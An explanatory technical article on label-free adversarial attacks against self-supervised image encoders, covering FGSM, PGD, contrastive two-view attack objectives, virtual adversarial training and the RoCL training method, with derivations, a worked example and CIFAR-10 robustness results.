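# Label-free adversarial attacks that maximise disagreement between two augmented views of the same input

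## Background: adversarial examples, encoders and augmented views

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. Usually the attacker starts from the correct answer, such as the label "cat" on a photograph, and searches for the change that moves the model's prediction furthest from it. In a label-free attack, the attacker doesn't have the correct answer. One family of these attacks takes two randomly altered versions of the same photograph and looks for a small perturbation that makes the network represent them as differently as possible. The idea comes from self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data to train networks to represent such versions similarly.

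### Attacks that use the label

An input with such a change is called an adversarial example. In a well-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified a photograph. They altered each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent, which no human viewer would notice.

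"Small" needs a definition, and the threat model supplies one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put it as follows. Let $g$ be a classifier that correctly assigns the input $x$ to class $c$, let $d$ be a distance between inputs, and let $\epsilon$ be the perturbation budget. A valid input $z$ is an adversarial example if

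$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon .$$

For images, the distance is most often the largest change to any pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and a common budget is 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, or 8/255. A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has access to neither and may compute the perturbation on another network in the hope that it transfers.

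The predicted class is awkward to optimise because it jumps from one value to another. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth substitute, the classification loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. This is normally the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does it in one step:

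$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attack moves every pixel up or down by the whole budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving too linearly. Take a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. Changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays the same. This explanation is more doubtful for deep networks, although the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works whether or not it is correct. *Computing Linear Restrictions of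 Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

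$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal S$ the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ a projection that returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. With a per-pixel budget, the projection simply clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For individual test images they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found many separate maxima with almost the same loss. From this they conjecture that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. Croce and Hein are less confident. A fixed step size can stall the search, and when the model is nearly certain of the correct class the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow and makes the network look more robust than it is.

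Both update rules contain the label $y$, which an attacker may not have. Sometimes the data are unlabelled. Training a robust network on unlabelled images requires a perturbation for each image, and Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) point out in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* that conventional attacks cannot produce one without labels. Semi-supervised methods of the time guessed labels for the unlabelled images, but they still needed some labelled images to do so. In other cases the attacker knows only part of the system. For example, a clinic might download a public image network and train its own skin lesion classifier on top of it. An attacker can download the same network but doesn't know the clinic's classes, and may not know that the clinic is classifying anything.

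### Encoders, projectors and heads

The public part of such a system is an encoder, a network $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a vector of features $h = f(x)$, called its representation. The model the clinic trains on those features is called a downstream head. The simplest head is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained while the encoder's weights stay frozen. Researchers use its accuracy as a rough measure of how good the features are.

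*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method for training encoders of this kind without labels. Its largest encoder reached 76.5% accuracy under a linear probe on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That matched a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained with labels, but SimCLR needed a ResNet-50 four times as wide to do so.

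During training, SimCLR adds a projector $g$, a small network with one hidden layer that maps the 2,048 features in $h$ to a vector $z = g(h)$ of 128 numbers. The training loss is computed on $z$. The projector is discarded after training because a linear probe on $h$ does better than one on $z$ by more than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues suspect that training causes the projector to drop information. To test this, they trained small networks to predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image. The predictions were right 67.6% of the time from $h$ but only 25.6% of the time from a $z$ of the same length, which is barely above chance. This matters for an attack because a downstream head receives $h$, and the perturbation that does the most damage to $z$ may not do the most damage to $h$.

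### Two views and the loss that makes them agree

Data augmentation means altering an input at random in ways that should not change its content. SimCLR crops a random part of the image and resizes it, distorts the colours and adds blur. Applying these steps twice, independently, produces two views of one image, called a positive pair. Views of two different images are called a negative pair. No human has to label anything, because the training program can track which image each view came from.

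The choice of augmentations strongly affects what a network learns. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so with cropping alone a network can match them by colour and learn little about shapes. Stronger colour distortion removes that shortcut. When Chen and colleagues raised the distortion from one-eighth to full strength, linear-probe accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

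A contrastive loss turns the pairs into a training signal. From a batch of $N$ images come $2N$ views. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the SimCLR loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones) and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The sum runs over all the other $2N-1$ views: the partner $j$ and $2(N-1)$ negatives. Training minimises the average over all positive pairs, in both orders. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent. InfoNCE, another common name in this literature, is a close relative that differs in the normalisation step, according to *Adaptive Multi-head Contrastive Learning* (2023).

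The formula is a cross-entropy loss for identifying which of the other $2N-1$ views came from the same image as view $i$. The correct answer is view $i$'s partner, which is known from the augmentation step without any labels, so an attack can use this loss in place of the classification loss.

The temperature sets how the negatives share the work. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, differentiate the loss and find that the total push away from the negatives always equals the pull towards the partner. Writing $s_{i,k}$ for the similarity between view $i$ and negative $k$, that negative's share of the push is

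$$r_{i,k} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,k}/\tau)}{\sum_{\text{negatives } m}\exp(s_{i,m}/\tau)}.$$

If two negatives have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the closer one is pushed away about 1.5 times as strongly as the other at $\tau = 1$, and about 55 times as strongly at $\tau = 0.1$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and only if it is closer than the partner. As $\tau$ approaches infinity, all negatives count equally. Wang and Liu trained on both limits. The network learned nothing useful at the zero limit, and its features at the infinite limit were clearly worse than those from the ordinary loss. Another drawback of a low temperature is that the nearest negatives are often pictures of the same kind of thing, and pushing them away breaks up groupings that would be useful to a downstream head. In SimCLR's own tests of four temperatures, 0.1 gave the best linear-probe accuracy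 at 64.4%, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

The gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero once the partner is far more similar to the anchor than any negative is, which leaves an attacker who is trying to increase the loss with little gradient to follow. A low temperature makes this happen sooner. Croce and Hein found the same vanishing gradient with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

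Some methods use no negatives. Without them, an encoder can make all positive pairs agree perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image, which makes it useless. BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) avoids this collapse by treating the two views differently. *Self-Labeling Refinement for Robust Representation Learning with Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2022) describes the design, in which an online network, made of an encoder, a projector and a predictor, receives one view and is trained to predict a target network's output for the other. The target network has no predictor and receives no gradient updates. Its weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights. BYOL then swaps the views and adds the two losses.

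It is less clear how much of this machinery is necessary. In the tests in *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), the only variant that did well without negatives had both the target network and the predictor. But the target network could be removed if the predictor was good enough. Without a target network, raising the predictor's learning rate gave 66.5% accuracy, while raising the projector's rate as well gave about 25%.

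Training, with or without negatives, lowers a loss to make two views of an image agree. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise that loss, which makes the views disagree.

### How strong an attack is, and what training on it is worth

Attacks are also a tool for defence. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, one looks for weights that do well on the worst perturbation within the budget:

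$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, usually PGD. In practice, training runs this attack on each batch of inputs and then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch.

The trained network is usually scored by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under attack. This figure is hard to interpret without the attack and the budget. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Seven-step PGD was less effective when the perturbations were computed on a separately trained copy of the network, leaving accuracy at 64.2%.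 Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

To make such scores comparable, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of the other two needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. They propose it as a minimal test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use it to rank models on a public leaderboard, and invite attacks tailored to particular defences as a further check. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that at 8/255 AutoAttack alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. That is a fair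 criticism of its realism, but it matters less for comparing how hard two networks are to fool. A more basic problem for encoders is that AutoAttack needs classes and correct labels, so researchers must first train a head, and the score then measures the encoder and head together.

All this makes "effective" an ambiguous word for an attack. It can refer to attack strength, the damage done to a fixed model, or to training value, the robustness or accuracy that a model gains from training on the attack. FGSM shows how far apart the two can be. Against an undefended MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues found that it cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, which makes it a strong attack. Yet networks trained on FGSM at large budgets had no robustness to PGD at all, because they had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier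 reported that FGSM training reduced a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the attack in that test was FGSM again. (At small budgets the two attacks find similar perturbations, and FGSM is a reasonable thing to train on.)

One also cannot infer the strength of the attack used in training from a trained model's robust accuracy. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD, the stronger attack, the networks assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks trained on the same attack became robust.

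Much of the work on label-free attacks measures how useful the attacks are for training, because the researchers mostly want robust encoders. Kim and colleagues, for instance, compare four losses for generating perturbations and call the contrastive loss the most effective, based on the accuracy of encoders trained with each. Finding out which loss produces the strongest attack would require running all four on one frozen encoder, with the same head and the same budget. They do test their attack on fixed networks in a separate experiment, but they don't compare the four losses there.

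## How a two-view attack is built, and when it changes a prediction

The attacker takes an input $x$ and draws two random augmentations, $t$ and $t'$. One view, $t(x)$, receives the perturbation. The other, $t'(x)$, stays as it is and serves as the reference, the point that the perturbed view should move away from. If $f$ is the encoder and $D$ measures how far apart two representations are, the attack looks for

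$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; D\big(f(t(x)+\delta),\,f(t'(x))\big).$$

A two-view attack differs from an ordinary attack only in its loss, which uses the representation of the other view in place of the correct label. FGSM and PGD therefore still apply. For PGD, the attacker computes $f(t'(x))$ once, holds it fixed, and takes the usual steps using the gradient of $D$, staying within $\epsilon$ of $t(x)$. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, but no labels, classes or downstream head.

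Many published attacks fit this pattern. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) gives a general form in which the attacker may maximise any differentiable loss that depends on the encoder, the clean input and the current perturbed input. An appendix rewrites attacks from several earlier papers in that form. The attacks differ mainly in their loss, what they compare the input with, and whether they process images one at a time or in batches.

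### Choosing the distance

If $D$ is squared distance, an attack can increase it by changing either the direction or the length of a feature vector. A change in length may not affect the prediction. In a linear head without bias terms, for example, doubling every feature doubles every class score, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. The attack may therefore use part of its perturbation budget on a change that has no effect on the prediction. Cosine similarity avoids this because it ignores length.

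When the network outputs class probabilities instead of features, the usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska allow any measure that is zero when the two representations are identical and positive otherwise.

The contrastive loss doesn't meet that condition because it also depends on the negatives, so it can be well above zero when the two views agree perfectly. Kim and colleagues found it the most effective loss to train on, but maximising it can bring the two views closer together, as the worked example below shows.

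### Choosing what to perturb

The attacker can also perturb both views:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\;\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; D\big(f(t(x)+\delta),\,f(t'(x)+\delta')\big).$$

In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) built both versions: Adversarial-to-Standard, which perturbs one view, and Adversarial-to-Adversarial, which perturbs both. The maximum disagreement with two perturbations is at least as large as with one, since the second perturbation, $\delta'$, may be zero. But any extra disagreement is mostly useful in training, where the program makes both views. A deployed model receives a single image, so perturbing a second view that it doesn't receive has no effect on its prediction.

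In both formulas the attacker adds the perturbation after the augmentation. This order suits training because the perturbed pixels go straight into the network. Kim and colleagues also prefer it because randomly augmented images give more diverse attacks than the original image would. It is less realistic for attacking someone else's system, because if that system crops and resizes its inputs, a perturbation designed for one crop may fail on the next.

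An attacker who can only change the image before it enters the system needs one perturbation that works for many augmentations. The objective becomes an average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,t'}\Big[D\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,f(t'(x))\big)\Big].$$

This applies expectation over transformation, a technique that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They draw new random transformations at every gradient step and differentiate through them to estimate the gradient of the average. The transformations must be differentiable, which is easy for rotations and rescalings but harder for rendering a 3D object.

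Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on attacks with a chosen target class, so their results cover robustness to transformations but not label-free attacks. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each attacked image under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, translation, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier predicted the attacker's class 96.4% of the time and the correct class 0.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% correct for the unattacked photographs. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial texture. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

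Athalye and colleagues report that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations. For example, surviving rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, translation and rescaling together. They could use larger perturbations because they penalised visible colour differences instead of setting a fixed per-pixel limit. With a fixed limit of 8/255, an attacker would have to accept a weaker effect on each view, and the loss is probably considerable for augmentations as strong as SimCLR's.

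The range of augmentations also determines how good the reference is. According to *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023), adversarial versions of contrastive learning adopted SimCLR's aggressive augmentations, which may not be the best choice. On CIFAR-10, these augmentations can turn images from different classes into entirely black or white views. Moving away from such a view means little, because it carries no information about $x$.

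### Why an input can't be its own reference at the start

Many attacks push the input away from its own clean representation instead of using a second view. Two recent papers on defending CLIP, a model that encodes images and text into one shared space, test their defences against such attacks. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) uses 50 steps at a budget of 4/255 to minimise the cosine similarity between the clean and the perturbed image, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) uses the same objective.

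The difficulty is the first step. Before the attack the two representations are identical, so $D$ is zero, its lowest possible value. A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum. For squared distance this is easy to see:

$$\nabla_\delta \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2 = 2J^\top\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. At $\delta=0$ the bracket is zero, the sign of zero is zero, and the attack never leaves the clean image. (Unsquared distance doesn't help, because it has a kink at that point and no gradient at all.)

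A random start solves the problem. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's PGD variant begins at a random point within the budget, and their one-step variant first adds a little noise. The alternative is to use second derivatives, as virtual adversarial training does. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced this method, the main label-free precursor of the contrastive attacks that Kim, Jiang and their colleagues published five years later.

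### Virtual adversarial training

The method works on a classifier that outputs a probability $p(y|x)$ for each class. For unlabelled inputs the correct answer is unknown, so Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, put the classifier's own current prediction in its place, as a "virtual" label. The attack looks for the perturbation $r$ that changes this prediction most, as measured by the KL divergence:

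$$r_{\text{vadv}}=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon} D\big[p(y|x),\,p(y|x+r)\big].$$

Here the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation and not the change to each pixel. Since the first derivative vanishes at $r=0$, the leading term for small perturbations is the second-order one:

$$D(r)\approx \tfrac12\, r^\top H r,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives at $r=0$. The perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that maximises this expression lies along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which $D$ curves upwards most steeply.

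Computing that eigenvector directly is impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so $H$ would have more than nine million entries. Miyato and colleagues use power iteration instead. They start from a random unit vector $d$, multiply it by $H$, rescale the result to unit length, and repeat. Each multiplication stretches the component along the dominant eigenvector more than the others, so $d$ turns towards it. They never need $H$ itself, because the gradient a tiny distance $\xi$ away from the input gives the product:

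$$Hd\approx\frac{\nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}.$$

One iteration was enough for good results. With one iteration, the procedure takes a tiny random step, computes the gradient there, and moves by the full budget in the gradient's direction. This is very similar to a one-step attack that starts from a little noise.

Miyato and colleagues found that searching for a perturbation direction gave lower test error than training on random perturbations, which skips the power iteration. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, the error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with virtual adversarial ones. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a small network, it was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial ones. When all MNIST labels were available, the method reached an error of 0.64%, slightly better than the 0.71% from the best variant of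 adversarial training that used the labels. All these errors were measured on clean test images, so they reflect the method's value for training rather than the strength of the attack.

### What a second view changes

With a second view, the two representations usually differ before the attack begins. Call that difference $a=f(t(x))-f(t'(x))$. If the encoder is roughly linear around $t(x)$, the squared distance after the perturbation is

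$$\|a+J\delta\|^2=\|a\|^2+2a^\top J\delta+\|J\delta\|^2 .$$

A clean-reference attack has $a=0$, which leaves only the last term. That term is largest for the perturbations the encoder is most sensitive to, but its gradient is zero at $\delta=0$. The middle term has gradient $2J^\top a$, so a two-view attack can start from $\delta=0$ without noise or second derivatives.

A usable gradient may not point in the best direction, because it depends on $a$, which reflects whatever the two augmentations changed, such as the colour balance. A one-step attack enlarges that existing disagreement, even if the encoder is much more sensitive to something else. In a multi-step attack, the last term matters more as the shift $J\delta$ grows, and the attack moves towards the more sensitive directions.

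The advantage also shrinks as self-supervised training succeeds, because training makes $a$ small. If an encoder represented both views identically, a distance-based two-view attack would get stuck just as a clean-reference attack does. In practice $a$ is rarely exactly zero, and FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small $a$ is enough unless rounding reduces it to zero.

Jiang and colleagues remark that attacking after augmentation can be seen as attacking from a random starting point. The comparison is loose, because a random start in PGD stays within $\epsilon$ of the original image, whereas a crop or colour change moves the pixels much further, and the budget is then measured from the augmented view.

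Negatives, the other images in the batch, can also supply a starting gradient. In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) perturb a view while comparing it with itself. A plain distance would give no gradient at the start, but they maximise a contrastive loss. If the features have unit length, the positive pair contributes nothing to the first gradient, and all of it comes from the negatives.

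### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose inputs are points in the plane and the encoder scales each one to length 1. The view under attack is $(1,0)$ and the reference is $(0.8,0.6)$, so their cosine similarity starts at 0.80. The attacker takes one sign step of 0.1.

The gradient of the similarity at $(1,0)$ is $(0,0.6)$. Its first component is zero because changing the first coordinate only changes the vector's length, which the encoder removes. To lower the similarity, the attacker steps against the gradient to $(1,-0.1)$. The encoder maps this to about $(0.995,-0.0995)$, and the similarity falls to 0.736. If the attacker also moves the reference by one step, to $(0.7,0.7)$, the similarity falls to 0.633.

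If $(1,0)$ were its own reference, the gradient would be zero. Power iteration would find the vertical direction, but the choice between up and down would be arbitrary, because a step either way lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.995. When the second view is the reference, the choice is no longer arbitrary, because a step down moves away from the reference.

If we now add a negative at $(0,1)$ and the attacker maximises the contrastive loss with a temperature of 0.5, the negative pulls the attacked view upwards more strongly than the reference pushes it down, so the step goes to $(1,0.1)$.

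| Goal of the step | Resulting input | Similarity to the reference | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | $(1,0)$ | 0.800 | 0.184 |
| Lower the cosine similarity | $(1,-0.1)$ | 0.736 | 0.172 |
| Raise the contrastive loss | $(1,0.1)$ | 0.856 | 0.199 |

Maximising disagreement between the two views and maximising the contrastive loss are different goals. The contrastive attack raises the loss but makes the views agree more, while the cosine attack makes them disagree more but lowers the loss.

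The gradient of the contrastive loss explains why. Let $z$ be the attacked representation, $v$ the reference, $n_k$ the negatives, $P$ the probability that the loss assigns to the correct partner, and $r_k$ each negative's share of the push, as defined in the background section. For unit-length vectors, the gradient with respect to $z$ is

$$\nabla_z L=\frac{1-P}{\tau}\Big(\sum_k r_k n_k - v\Big),$$

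of which only the part that turns $z$ counts. An attack that follows this gradient moves away from the reference and towards a weighted average of the negatives. If the negatives lie in roughly the same direction as the reference but further away, as in the example, their pull wins. With a larger budget, the attack would carry the view right through the reference. At that point the two views agree perfectly, yet the loss is 0.371, twice its initial value.

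If the negative were at $(0,-1)$ instead, both attacks would step to $(1,-0.1)$, so whether the two goals conflict depends on which other images are in the batch. The example was built to make them conflict, so it can't show how often they do in an encoder with thousands of features and hundreds of negatives.

### When a linear head changes its answer

Neither goal mentions the prediction of a downstream head, which is what the attacker usually wants to change. Take a linear head that gives class $k$ the score $w_k^\top h+b_k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose that it predicts class $c$ for the clean features $h$. Its margin over class $k$ is the difference between the two scores:

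$$m_k=(w_c-w_k)^\top h+b_c-b_k .$$

If the attack shifts the features by $\Delta$, class $k$ overtakes class $c$ exactly when

$$(w_k-w_c)^\top\Delta>m_k .$$

The prediction changes exactly when, for at least one class $k$, the part of the shift along the difference between the two weight vectors is large enough to overcome the margin.

The shift must therefore be longer than $m_k/\|w_k-w_c\|$, the distance from $h$ to the boundary between the two classes. A shift that long doesn't always change the prediction, because it can run parallel to the boundary. This makes label-free objectives more dependable for defence than for attack. If no perturbation within the budget can shift the features as far as the nearest boundary, no attack within that budget can change the prediction, whether or not it uses labels.

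In the example, the step to $(1,-0.1)$ shifts the features by about 0.0996, almost all of it in the second coordinate. A head with its boundary at a second coordinate of −0.05 has a margin of 0.05, so its prediction flips when that coordinate falls by 0.0995. A head with its boundary at a first coordinate of 0.9 has a margin of 0.1, and its prediction stays the same because the first coordinate falls by only 0.005. Moving that boundary to 0.95 would give both heads the same margin, but the step would still not change the second head's prediction. No perturbation of at most 0.1 per coordinate could flip this head's prediction, even if the attacker knew the label.

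The contrastive step to $(1,0.1)$ does worse here because it doesn't change the prediction of the head with its boundary at −0.05. The point $(1,0.1)$ lies between the two clean views, meaning it is a sum of positive multiples of them. Any linear head without bias terms that assigns both clean views to one class must therefore assign $(1,0.1)$ to that class too. Moving away from the reference at least takes the view out of the region where such a head must give the same prediction.

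In high dimensions the direction matters even more. A shift in a random direction among 2,048 features typically has only about 1/45 of its length along any given weight difference. Real attacks probably do better than that, because encoders and heads tend to rely on some of the same directions, and a head with many classes has many boundaries to cross. But the attacker can't check this without the head. A changed prediction also isn't always a success, since the attack may correct a prediction that was wrong on the clean input.

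### Attacking through the projector

The attack direction can also be wrong because the attacker's loss and the downstream head use different representations. Kim and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues compute their contrastive losses on the projector's output $z=g(h)$, while the head receives the encoder's features $h$. To first order, a small shift $\Delta$ in the features changes the projector's output by $G\Delta$, where $G$ is the matrix of the projector's derivatives, so any part of the shift that $G$ maps to zero has no effect on the attacker's loss.

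SimCLR's projector reduces 2,048 features to 128, so at any given input, at least 1,920 independent directions in feature space leave $z$ unchanged to first order. A head may rely on some of these directions. Predicting an image's rotation, for instance, requires information that the projector largely discards, so an attack through the projector gets little gradient for changing the relevant features. The attack may also use its perturbation budget on features that strongly affect $z$ but that the head ignores. Similarly, training an encoder so that its projector output resists attack may still leave its features vulnerable.

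How much this weakens the attack in practice depends on the overlap between what the projector keeps and what the head uses. The overlap can be substantial, because perturbations that Kim and colleagues computed through a projector also lowered the accuracy of separately trained classifiers. An attacker who has only the public encoder, as in the setting of Petrov and Kwiatkowska, can measure $D$ directly on $h$. That removes the mismatch with the projector, but the shift must still move $h$ across one of the head's decision boundaries to change the prediction.

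## RoCL: making a model confuse one image with another

Kim and colleagues based their attack on SimCLR's matching task, in which the network is given one view of an image and must pick out the other view of the same image from the rest of the batch. Their perturbation raises the contrastive loss of one view, so that the network tends to match it with a different image. They call the attack instance-wise because it targets the identity of a single image (the instance) rather than its class. They designed the attack for use in training, and named the training method Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL).

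### The attack

The attack runs PGD on one view, $t(x)$, with the other view, $t'(x)$, as the reference and the other images in the batch as negatives. Each step is

$$t(x)^{i+1}=\Pi_{B(t(x),\epsilon)}\Big(t(x)^i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{t(x)^i}L_{\text{con}}(t(x)^i,\{t'(x)\},\{t(x)_{\text{neg}}\})\big)\Big),$$

where $B(t(x),\epsilon)$ is the set of images within $\epsilon$ of $t(x)$ at every pixel. (The equation in the main paper has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would lower the loss. The algorithm in the appendix has the plus.) During training the attack takes seven steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.0314, or 8/255. The batch holds 512 images, the temperature is 0.5, and the loss works on the 128 numbers that come out of the projector.

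Confusing two images is easier than confusing two classes. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about 51 of the 511 other images in a batch belong to the same class as $x$. If the attack makes one cat look like another, the contrastive loss goes up, but a classifier that recognises cats still gives the right answer. The gradient even favours such mistakes, because it gives the most weight to the negatives closest to $x$. At a temperature of 0.5, another cat with a similarity of 0.7 gets 2.7 times the weight of a dog with a similarity of 0.2.

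Later researchers have criticised the attack for having no target. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) found in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* that it often produces ineffective perturbations. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments*, Wahed, Tabassum and Lourentzou (2022) steer the perturbation towards images from other clusters.

### Training on the attacked view

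In ordinary adversarial training, the network minimises the same loss that the attack maximises. RoCL's main loss differs slightly. It compares the clean view $t(x)$ with two partners at once, the other view and the attacked version of itself:

$$L_{\text{RoCL}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{p}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{p}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_p)/\tau)+\sum_{n}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_n)/\tau)}.$$

Here $z$ is the projector's output for $t(x)$, $p$ runs over the positive set $\{t'(x),\,t(x)^{adv}\}$, and $n$ runs over the negatives. Minimising this loss pulls the attacked view towards the image it came from, while including $t'(x)$ among the positives retains the ordinary SimCLR objective.

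Putting both partners inside one logarithm has a side effect. Write $s_{adv}$ and $s_{clean}$ for the similarities of $t(x)$ to its attacked version and to the other view. Differentiating the loss shows that the attacked version's share of the total pull is

$$\frac{\exp(s_{adv}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{adv}/\tau)+\exp(s_{clean}/\tau)}.$$

If the attack has cut $s_{adv}$ to 0.1 while $s_{clean}$ is 0.9, only 17% of the correction goes to repairing the damage. This share shrinks as the attack does more damage.

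Kim and colleagues also add a second term, which compares the attacked view directly with $t'(x)$:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{RoCL}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{con}}\big(t(x)^{adv},\{t'(x)\},\{t(x)_{\text{neg}}\}\big),\qquad \lambda=\tfrac{1}{256}.$$

This term is exactly the loss that the attack raised, and it doesn't have the side effect, because the attacked view no longer shares the pull with a clean partner. Its weight is tiny, though. The main paper leaves the term out, and a NeurIPS reviewer of Kim and colleagues' work complained that it seemed important but was not justified.

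Plotting the representations gives a rough check that the procedure works. Attacked views land far from other views of the same image in an ordinary SimCLR encoder, but close to them in an encoder trained with RoCL.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Kim and colleagues test each frozen encoder with a linear head trained on clean images, and attack the two together with 20 steps of PGD that use the correct label. The scores therefore measure how well training on instance-wise attacks prepares an encoder for class-wise ones. These are the results for a ResNet18, a small standard image network:

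| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.25% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| RoCL | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| RoCL, with a head trained on attacked images | 80.43% | 47.69% | 15.53% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 14.47% |

The column for 16/255 needs a caveat. In the appendix, Kim and colleagues give the larger test budget as 0.072, which is about 18/255.

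SimCLR has the best clean accuracy but almost no robustness. RoCL loses 7.5 points of clean accuracy and gains about nine-tenths of the robustness that supervised adversarial training adds, even though it trains its encoder without labels, which was surprising in 2020.

At 8/255, RoCL beats the supervised network only on the ResNet18, and only when its linear head also trains on attacked images, which are made using labels. With the larger ResNet50, the same combination scores 45.33%, while supervised adversarial training scores 46.76%. TRADES, a stronger supervised method that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, reaches 48.01% on the ResNet18 and 53.49% on the ResNet50. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RoCL with an ordinary head again comes close to supervised adversarial training, at 19.31% against 20.09%.

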